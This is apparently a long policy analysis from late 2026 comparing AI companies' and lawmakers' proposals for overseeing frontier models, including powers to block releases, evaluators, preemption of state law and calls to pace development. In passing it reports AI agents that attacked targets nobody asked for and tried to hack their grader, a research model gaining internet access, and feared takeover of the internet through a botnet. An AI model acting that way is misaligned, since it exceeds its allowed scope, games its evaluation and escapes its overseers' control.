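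These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Colorado's act mainly concerned discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, whereas SB 1047 and Hassabis's plan deal with catastrophic risk. xAI made a similar distinction in Europe, where it signed the code of practice's safety chapter but refused to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright. It seems to accept some oversight of extreme dangers and to resist rules about what its models say or learn from. But its opposition can have more effect than its support, since a lawsuit can overturn a law, while praising a framework doesn't commit xAI to anything.

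Musk also signed the accord that Trump presented to AI executives in September, as did Amodei, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord relies on self-regulation with independent auditors. A critic cited in Engadget's *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk* objects that it lets companies "define what counts as safety".

### The plans compared

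Hassabis has his own row because he asks for more than Google does. "Not stated" means the plan or interviews discussed above do not answer the question.

| Plan | Models covered | Who assesses them | Who could stop a release | Who pays | State safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | The most capable | CAISI, with outside auditors and assessors | The developer | Congress funds CAISI; developers hire auditors | Congress would preempt them |
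| Google, June | Above 10^26 operations at first, then by capability | The developer, with a yearly outside audit | The developer; no veto spelled out for the FARO | Industry | Federal government should lead on national security |
| Hassabis, July | Those above set benchmark scores | A standards body, with federal agencies | The standards body, after a voluntary phase | Mostly industry | Not stated |
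| Meta, August | New frontier models | Government sees checkpoints; Meta's board reviews releases | The developer, including its board | Developers supply engineers | Not stated |
| Microsoft, July to October | Not stated | Independent experts | Those experts, in cases still to be defined | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Sued over Colorado's AI Act |

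### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can guide someone with no laboratory experience through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. The company has trained the model to refuse, but its testers get past the refusal in one attempt out of twenty. If attempts are independent, a person who tries 14 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A rival is about to launch a similar product, and the company wants to release its model anyway.

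Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would have to assess the danger, add safeguards and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. CAISI would also test the model, with help from government biologists, and might recommend holding it back until its refusals worked better. The developer could still release it the next day, but would then have to publish CAISI's findings, with sensitive details removed, and defend its decision. Few developers would want to announce that they had ignored a federal warning about biological weapons, so the publication requirement would discourage release. It would be least effective when the developer feared losing the market to a rival, as in this case. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer might have no findings to publish.

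Under Google's plan, the outcome would depend on the company's framework. If the framework barred release at this level of risk, the company would have to improve the safeguards or make a false attestation, which an auditor might discover months later. If the framework required only that the model be trained to refuse, the company could attest truthfully and go ahead. The FARO would receive the attestation, but Google does not say whether it would also receive the test results. Security agencies might learn more, because Google also wants developers to give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive fields, but the public would not see the audit.

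During the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan, a company could decline to share its model for testing, or share it and ignore the results. In the mandatory phase, the standards body would test the model and could keep it off the American market. A ban would work for a model that customers reach through the company's servers. But if the company published the weights in another country, Americans could download them within minutes, so a ban would work only if foreign governments cooperated.

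Under Zuckerberg's proposal, the government might learn of the danger first, while the model was still training. It might also miss the danger, since an ability can appear late in training, or only after the developer has added tools and further instruction. Officials could warn hospitals and gene-synthesis companies, but they could not repair human biology as they would software. The company would decide whether to release the model. If it had copied Meta's arrangement, its board would check the model against criteria the board had approved, and if they allowed the release, the government would have no further say.

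The licensing body that Microsoft supported in 2023 could have refused permission. Smith's more recent proposal would lead to the same result if governments put models with this ability on the list of those that need expert approval, and few models seem to be stronger candidates. His emergency brake would let the company shut the model down after a first misuse, but only on its own servers. Musk's statements don't make clear what he would want in this case. If xAI had trained the model, SB 53 would still require it to publish a summary of its risk assessment. OpenAI's plan would replace that duty with a federal one.

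The government already has some power to act against a model without any of these plans. Smith told Nolan that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and turned to export controls when it declined. They could try the same with this model, although legal experts doubted that the Fable order would have survived a court challenge. Unless Congress also removed that option, officials could still order the withdrawal of a model released against CAISI's advice, using a law written for other purposes and with no published test for when it applies.

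## Anthropic's published framework and the draft bill it gave to Congress

In June 2026, Anthropic published a plan for federal oversight that would let the government block dangerous models. OpenAI and Google published plans the same month, but OpenAI's left the final decision on releasing a model to its developer, and Google's did not specify a government veto. Four months later, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. Several people who had campaigned for AI safety laws thought the bill would make blocking a model harder than it already was.

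### The framework of June 2026

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed rules for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The rules would cover a laboratory with no revenue that spent $1.5 billion on research, but not a start-up that trained an equally capable model while earning $50 million and spending $400 million. Anthropic expected dangerous models to become cheaper to train and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later.

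Developers would have to test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. They would publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify each year that they had done so. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any model used only inside the company that was substantially riskier than its public ones. The reports should allow someone who reads only the public information to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who knows everything the developer knows.

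Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the most capable models and question the developer. It would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the company's main claims and whether the redactions were justified. This review would be much more searching than that of Google's auditors, who would check only whether a developer had kept its promises. Anthropic also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common fund could pay the evaluators.

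Anthropic was less definite about the power to block a model, and offered legislators a set of options. An agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

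The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The first three grounds would not require proof that a model was dangerous, so a company could be barred from releasing its next model because it gave its evaluator only two days with the previous one.

To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to seek these remedies in court. Anthropic added that the agency might act first in an emergency, but its order would be reversed after a set period if a court did not uphold it. Legislators could also bar the agency from relying on its own view of the risk and require it to treat equally capable models alike.

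Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary published with the framework, said that the blocking power should go beyond both current law and the proposals then before Congress. It also said preemption should be "surgical". Under the framework, Congress should override state law only if it enacted rules at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic had proposed, and only for the specific functions those rules covered. Compliance with federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. The framework's second half concerns public spending on defences against biological and cyber attacks.

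A federal law could meet Anthropic's condition for preemption and still be weaker than the state laws it replaces, because the condition compares it only with Anthropic's own proposals. For example, Congress could meet the condition on incident reporting by adopting the framework's 15-day deadline for developers to report a critical safety incident, while New York's law gives them 72 hours.

### The draft bill

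Politico reported on the draft on 16 October 2026. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Like the framework, the draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and undergo independent evaluation.

Under the draft bill, the government could stop a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would kill or badly injure over 50 people, or do damage worth over $1 billion. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, adds a fourth source, automated research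 that makes those dangers worse. The list would then match the framework's four categories.

Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. If the 72 hours begin only then, an evaluator that noticed a danger in the first week of a month-long review could wait until the review was over to report it.

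To suspend the model, Commerce would have to petition the federal district court in Washington, show that the danger was imminent, and explain why a less restrictive measure would not be enough. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

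The draft would also override state and local rules on disclosing risks to the public, outside audits and incident reporting, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reported. Hashim points out that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. States could still protect children and whistleblowers, and people could still sue for damages under state common law.

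An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the framework's proposals. That description fits most of the duties on developers, but in two respects the company asked for more than it had in June. The draft would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release, and it would require developers to report a model that broke out of containment and got into outside systems.

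The draft's enforcement provisions are much weaker than the framework's. The June framework listed going to court as one of several possible safeguards, and it treated a missing report or an unqualified evaluator as reason enough to hold up a developer's next model. Under the draft, only a court could stop a model, and only if a catastrophe were imminent. The draft also omits the framework's ideas for rating evaluators and assigning them at random. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, concluded that by Anthropic's June standard the draft should not override state laws. He was right, since the company had made preemption conditional on a federal law that matched its strongest proposals.

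### Emergency orders and rulemaking in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion and also requires the danger to be imminent. But the bill as introduced would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model and defend the decision afterwards.

The secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding, without advance notice if the danger was too imminent to allow it. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would expire a week after that ruling or 45 days after the order took effect, whichever came first. The secretary could issue a final order before then, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on a fresh finding.

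No court could review the provisional order until there was a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A judge could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

An under secretary of commerce would also have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and would have to review them every year. A developer could no longer comply by writing itself an undemanding plan, as it can under SB 53. The same official would license the outside assessors, and would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Anthropic's draft has no licences and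 lets evaluators certify themselves. It also gives Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as a safe model.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls the bill's rulemaking authority narrow, and it is narrow in that the under secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. The under secretary therefore could not extend the law to models that took less computing power to train, even if they had dangerous capabilities.

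| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for stopping a model | Missing reports, a poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk that no milder measure would prevent |
| Who can stop it | An agency or a court, as legislators choose | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
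| Evaluators | Government standards, possibly licences | Licensed by Commerce | Registered with Commerce, self-certified |
| New rules without a new law | Yearly review of which developers are covered; possibly more | Minimum requirements, reviewed yearly | Almost none |
| State rules overridden | Only functions that a rigorous federal law covers | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Rules on the same three subjects, and state suspensions of models |

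The clause barring other agencies is less unusual than some coverage implied. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, since it would make the secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) presents the clause in Anthropic's draft as part of an effort to concentrate power in a single agency.

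### A danger just below the threshold

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can plan and carry out ransomware attacks on hospitals, and estimates that one attack would kill or seriously injure 40 people and cause $900 million of damage. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could not ask a judge to stop the model, because neither figure is high enough and the law would not combine them. Three such attacks in a year would kill or seriously injure 120 people and cause $2.7 billion of damage. The FRONTIER Act counts only the harm from a single incident, and if the draft does the same, those totals would not qualify either.

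The evaluator's forecast would also cover a range of outcomes. If it gave a 10 per cent chance that more than 50 people would die or be seriously injured, Commerce could argue that this was a foreseeable risk of passing the threshold. The FRONTIER Act requires such a risk to be "material" but sets no minimum probability. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to decide without deferring to the department's experts or the evaluator, perhaps while the model was already on sale.

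The estimate of 40 casualties might fall below the framework's threshold too, because Anthropic recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's. But an agency could have delayed the developer's next release if, for instance, the evaluator had not had enough time to test the hospital attacks properly.

If the ban on state action covers only suspensions on grounds of catastrophic risk, as Hashim describes it, a state court might still be able to stop a model that threatened 40 people but not one that threatened 60.

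The government could not use the new blocking power against a model that endangered only a few people, but the developer would still have to publish its tests and undergo evaluation, and victims could sue. Mother Jones therefore went too far in writing that the government would be unable to regulate such a model. None of the incidents that the leading laboratories had disclosed by early November had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

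### The dispute

The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, collected this and other responses. He found the draft unacceptable and doubted that it would make people safer than having no new law. He also objected to the timing, because the FRONTIER Act was already a compromise and a series of incidents with AI agents since July had made stronger laws more likely to pass. A weak federal law enacted before the new Congress met would have overridden state laws just as states were preparing to strengthen them.

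Nathan Calvin of Encode objected most to the combination of a weak federal power and a ban on state action. He noted that the draft would require judges to consider the harm done by stopping a model but not the harm of leaving it running. Because state courts can already issue injunctions under their general powers, he thought the draft would make it harder than existing law does to restrict a dangerous model. His argument gains some force from a pending case in which, thezvi reports, eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. Nobody knows whether a judge would grant the request. The FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that do not single out AI developers, while Anthropic's draft might prevent states from seeking such an order.

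Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favorable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic for proposing a bill when other frontier developers had not. He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act by keeping auditors in place continuously and giving them better access to information. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also liked the access provisions, though Exame reports that the group wanted the government to set binding standards and inspect systems itself. Even Hashim, who thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, praised its rules on companies' security and on models that escape containment.

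Bullock still considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, especially on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He regarded licences for auditors as the bare minimum, because without them auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome review. Anthropic had warned of the same problem in June, calling it evaluator shopping, so it knew of the danger when it left licensing out of the draft.

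Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied on 18 October that the draft was a translation of the framework and did not contain everything the company would like in law. He said ideas from Amodei's September essay on slowing development were too new to include. He also said some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a law that put no limits on either state or federal regulation, so Anthropic had to address preemption if it wanted to help a bill advance.

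He conceded most on state law. He said Anthropic would revise the preemption clause to make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, which the company had taken from California's SB 53. That law uses them to identify the risks that companies must plan for and report, but gives the state no power to block a release. Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the federal government could act, and would also require the risk to be imminent.

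Cimino defended requiring a court order, comparing it to how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals. He said courts should apply a meaningful standard to such a substantial power, but not one so high that nobody could use it. Thezvi answered that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to intervene first and argue afterwards. Irreversibility is a good point, but it applies mainly to loss of control and to the release of a model's weights or a pathogen. If the law allowed temporary orders before a full hearing, a judge could act within hours on a model that runs on its developer's servers.

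The same post argued that the thresholds were too high because OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would not have triggered anything. It is right that the break-in would not have activated the blocking power. But if the draft works as Cimino described it, the break-in would have triggered the reporting requirement, since developers would have to report a model that escaped and got into another organisation's systems.

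Anthropic also promised proposals on stricter incident reporting, requirements for evaluators and ways to prevent evaluator shopping. On 5 November Baker Botts still described the bill as "an early, private draft". Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised text since.

### Fear of the executive and commercial interest

Anthropic had recently seen how officials could use such powers. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, during their dispute over military uses of Claude. By May the government was reportedly negotiating a new contract for classified work that would omit the clause allowing all lawful uses and ban using the model on Americans' data, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

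The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the Commerce Department issued an export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and that both models then stayed offline until 1 July. In five months, the same administration had banned Anthropic's products, negotiated to buy them again, and cut off the newest ones for almost three weeks.

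Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could keep a model offline for up to 45 days before a court could hear most objections. Bullock thought that even someone who took safety seriously might want to weaken the bill's emergency and rulemaking powers, since a hostile president could abuse them most easily. The journalist Kelsey Piper also read the draft as the work of a company terrified that the executive branch could make it stop at any moment.

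This explanation accounts well for the court order and the judge's freedom to disregard the department's view, but it has a serious weakness. Cimino said the draft would leave in place export controls and the government's other national security powers, which officials had used against Anthropic. The draft as he described it would therefore not have prevented the Pentagon ban or the June order, and would only have avoided giving the executive another such power.

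Fear of the president also does not explain why Anthropic would override state laws, since no state had tried to punish the company for its views. It only partly explains why evaluators would not need licences. An administration could harass a developer by revoking its evaluator's licence, but Congress could reduce that danger by setting the qualifications in law, and the framework's random assignment would make favouritism harder.

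Commercial interest explains more of the draft. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $120 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, so a 45-day order covering all its models could have cost it more than $5 billion. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike a business that an official can shut down overnight. Preemption would also give it one set of disclosure and audit rules to follow. But a company concerned only with profit would have had little reason to ask for evaluators to have broad access, for reports on containment failures, or for courts to have the power to halt its internal research.

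The two motives are hard to separate because Anthropic would lose the same revenue from an abusive shutdown as from a justified one. The framework had already described an emergency order that would expire unless a court upheld it, which would guard against abuse without making the government wait for a judge. Anthropic left that option out of the draft, which suggests it was protecting itself from justified shutdowns as well as abusive ones.

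## The 2026 calls to slow AI development, and who could stop a model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked Anthropic, his own company, and every other frontier developer to improve their models more slowly than they could. In October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company's draft bill left out the essay's ideas because they were too new.

More than 1,000 employees of the developers had already made a similar request in late July, in an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability.

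### What Amodei asked for in September

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he thought this could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The break-in is good evidence that agents can misbehave this way, but the timeline depends on his forecast of how fast their abilities will grow.

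He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn much from current models, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which meant desks, badges and company laptops, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

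By "pacing", Amodei meant that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders would confirm they had. He did not mean halting training or technical progress. This definition does not specify how much slower development should be. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice, and that endorsing the idea was far easier than defending any of the flawed mechanisms for doing it.

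The second step also has a legal problem. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. If several developers agreed to hold back new models for three months, customers would have fewer models to choose from, and a court might treat the developers like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. A statute would avoid the antitrust problem because each company would be obeying the law, not an agreement with its rivals.

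### Rivals agree and governments refuse

Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support soon after the essay appeared, according to Alberto, who writes the blog The Algorithmic Bridge. Altman said OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing".

Altman agreed with Amodei about the danger but asked less of Congress. In a statement on 14 September, covered in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said that developers' existing safety policies dealt mainly with the release of finished models and that attention now had to move to how companies develop them. OpenAI had begun to write a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable. He accepted that such work would slow progress. He welcomed a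 federal framework but said that companies needed neither legislation nor an antitrust exemption to begin. He said OpenAI would most clearly need the government's help with international coordination.

This agreement required little of the companies, because none of Amodei's rivals had promised to delay a particular model. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release more advanced models.

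President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also criticized the proposal, describing it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September the administration offered the companies an alternative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Trump signed it with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign.

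The accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments in full:

- Each company will have internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking into other systems.
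- An internal team will check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the process and receive everyone's reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

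None of this slows development or lets anyone outside a company stop a model. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Zuckerberg thought it a significant step that the leaders of every major American laboratory had accepted several layers of review. His view is reasonable, since xAI and Meta had previously promised much less outside auditing than Anthropic.

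In December the White House added deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The public can now check whether the companies keep to the schedule. But the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and they face no penalty for missing either date.

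### Two submissions to California

California was meanwhile considering binding rules. On 18 September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which told state agencies to recommend by 16 November further safety measures for the most powerful AI systems. The order imposed no new duties on developers. Anthropic replied on 15 October and OpenAI on 20 October. The Russian article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* compares their replies.

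Anthropic proposed that the state's attorney general should be able to ask a court to suspend a model if an independent assessment confirmed a risk of catastrophic damage. The suspension could cover the model's release, internal use or further development. Developers would also build "circuit breakers" to contain a problem at the level of one agent, one customer or the whole model. A common fund run by the state would pay evaluators so they would not depend on the companies they assessed.

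OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and to use them when a threat arose. It avoided the word "switch" because no single button works for every system. Depending on the danger, a company might have to stop a training run, isolate an agent, cut off its access to tools or the network, or suspend a service. Developers, cloud providers and businesses that deploy models would each be responsible for the operations they control. OpenAI pointed out that a developer cannot always switch off independent copies of an open-weight model. It also wanted yearly compliance audits, with separate technical assessments whenever serious risks appeared during training, testing or internal use.

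The two methods suit different emergencies. During an incident like the one at Hugging Face, a developer can cut off an agent within minutes, whereas a court might need days and would have to find a risk of catastrophe in an event that had caused little damage. A court order is more useful when the developer knows about a danger and continues anyway. OpenAI's proposal would make continuing unlawful, but the developer's own staff would still control the model. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly said that independent overseers should check a developer's failures to act as well as its actions.

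Both companies had changed their positions since 2024. SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability, and OpenAI opposed the bill, although mainly because a state would enforce it. Anthropic had worried that the bill's injunction power was too broad. Anthropic's new position was also hard to reconcile with the draft federal bill it was circulating that month, which would have taken away the power it asked California to create, though it soon promised to revise the federal bill's treatment of state law.

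Newsom's advisers went further than either company when they recommended in November that the state itself be able to order emergency shutdowns.

### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now set out five principles for legislation. They would require:

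- risk assessments before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release;
- testing by government agencies or by organisations they license, with a government power to block dangerous models;
- embedded evaluators;
- a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successors;
- thresholds of capability that a developer may not pass without adequate safeguards.

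The blocking power would cover training and internal use as well as commercial release, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thought that the blocking power and the thresholds together came close to a licence to train, and that the power was the essay's most far-reaching idea but got the least attention. Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, but came to prefer thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

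These proposals are much stronger than the October draft bill, which required an imminent catastrophe and a court order before the government could act. Amodei now wanted an agency to be able to act on an "unacceptable" risk through a defined administrative process. He also wrote that a federal law should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly agreed on both points. But Anthropic published strong principles in June and then wrote a weaker bill, so its next draft will be better evidence of what it wants than Amodei's essay is.

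The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei wants Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using a new frontier model in research on future models. A qualified agency could extend the period. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said that AI could not yet do this but might be able to soon. Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems.

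A fixed wait slows development more when research is faster. Suppose a developer starts work on each model only after the wait for the last one is over. If it needs 120 days to build a model, it could produce three a year without a wait and about two with a 60-day wait. If automation cut the building time to 10 days, it could produce 36 a year without a wait and only five with one. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The effect today would be smaller than in this example, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

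Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which society could raise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They reasoned that people might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main requirement at the first threshold would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing. Monitoring is getting harder because newer models may do more of their computation without writing out their reasoning, Brockman explained, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

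OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is on average as unsure about the next token (a word or part of one) as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity gives regulators a single number that is hard to dispute, but it depends on the text used. OpenAI's November post *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the perplexity of base models on the company's own code, so an industry standard would need a text that every developer could use and none had trained on. Later training and new tools can also make a model more dangerous without changing its base model's score, which is a reason to use perplexity only alongside other tests, as OpenAI proposes.

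Parekh noted that the main difference between the two statements is that Amodei wants Congress to act and an agency to enforce the rules, while Altman and Brockman named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Altman called his proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

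### What the companies already do, and at what cost

Both companies cited their own delays in support of shared rules. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. On 30 November it also announced that it would keep each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Freedom Bunker noted that safety work is exempt.

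OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The pause was a response to an incident in which, according to OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, a research model gained limited internet access.

| Demand | Already done voluntarily | Cost so far | In a law or bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before training or internal use | In part: Anthropic's risk reports, OpenAI's safety cases | Staff time and some delay | SB 53 requires summaries of risks from internal use |
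| Government power to block release or training | No; only a law can create it | None | FRONTIER Act, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and, with narrower access, OpenAI | Outsiders see confidential work | Anthropic's draft provides for continuing access |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps build others | Anthropic waits 14 days | Slower research | No bill; California's advisers recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement |
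| Safeguards before each capability threshold | In part, under policies the companies can rewrite | Anthropic: at least six weeks; OpenAI: 11 days | No bill with such thresholds |
| Mandatory shutdown mechanisms | OpenAI says it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds | Engineering work | SB 1047, vetoed; a federal bill by Ted Lieu |
| Limits on superintelligence | No limit announced | None | A bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban it |

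Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced his bill in July. It would require companies to report incidents and would set up a procedure for responding, from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

Nobody has reliably estimated the losses from the delays. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so it mostly lost time. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI reported a "real competitive cost" without giving a figure, though Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

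These delays show that a company can slow down without a law, which is the administration's argument for not passing one. But Anthropic's voluntary wait is about a quarter as long as the shortest one it wants Congress to impose on everyone, and it can drop its own rule whenever a rival gets ahead.

### Capture, marketing and half measures

In July, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, saw merit in Hassabis's idea for a standards body. By August he was calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line for tests, China would win and the system would become "pure regulatory capture". He had earlier accused Anthropic of pursuing a strategy that endangered start-ups.

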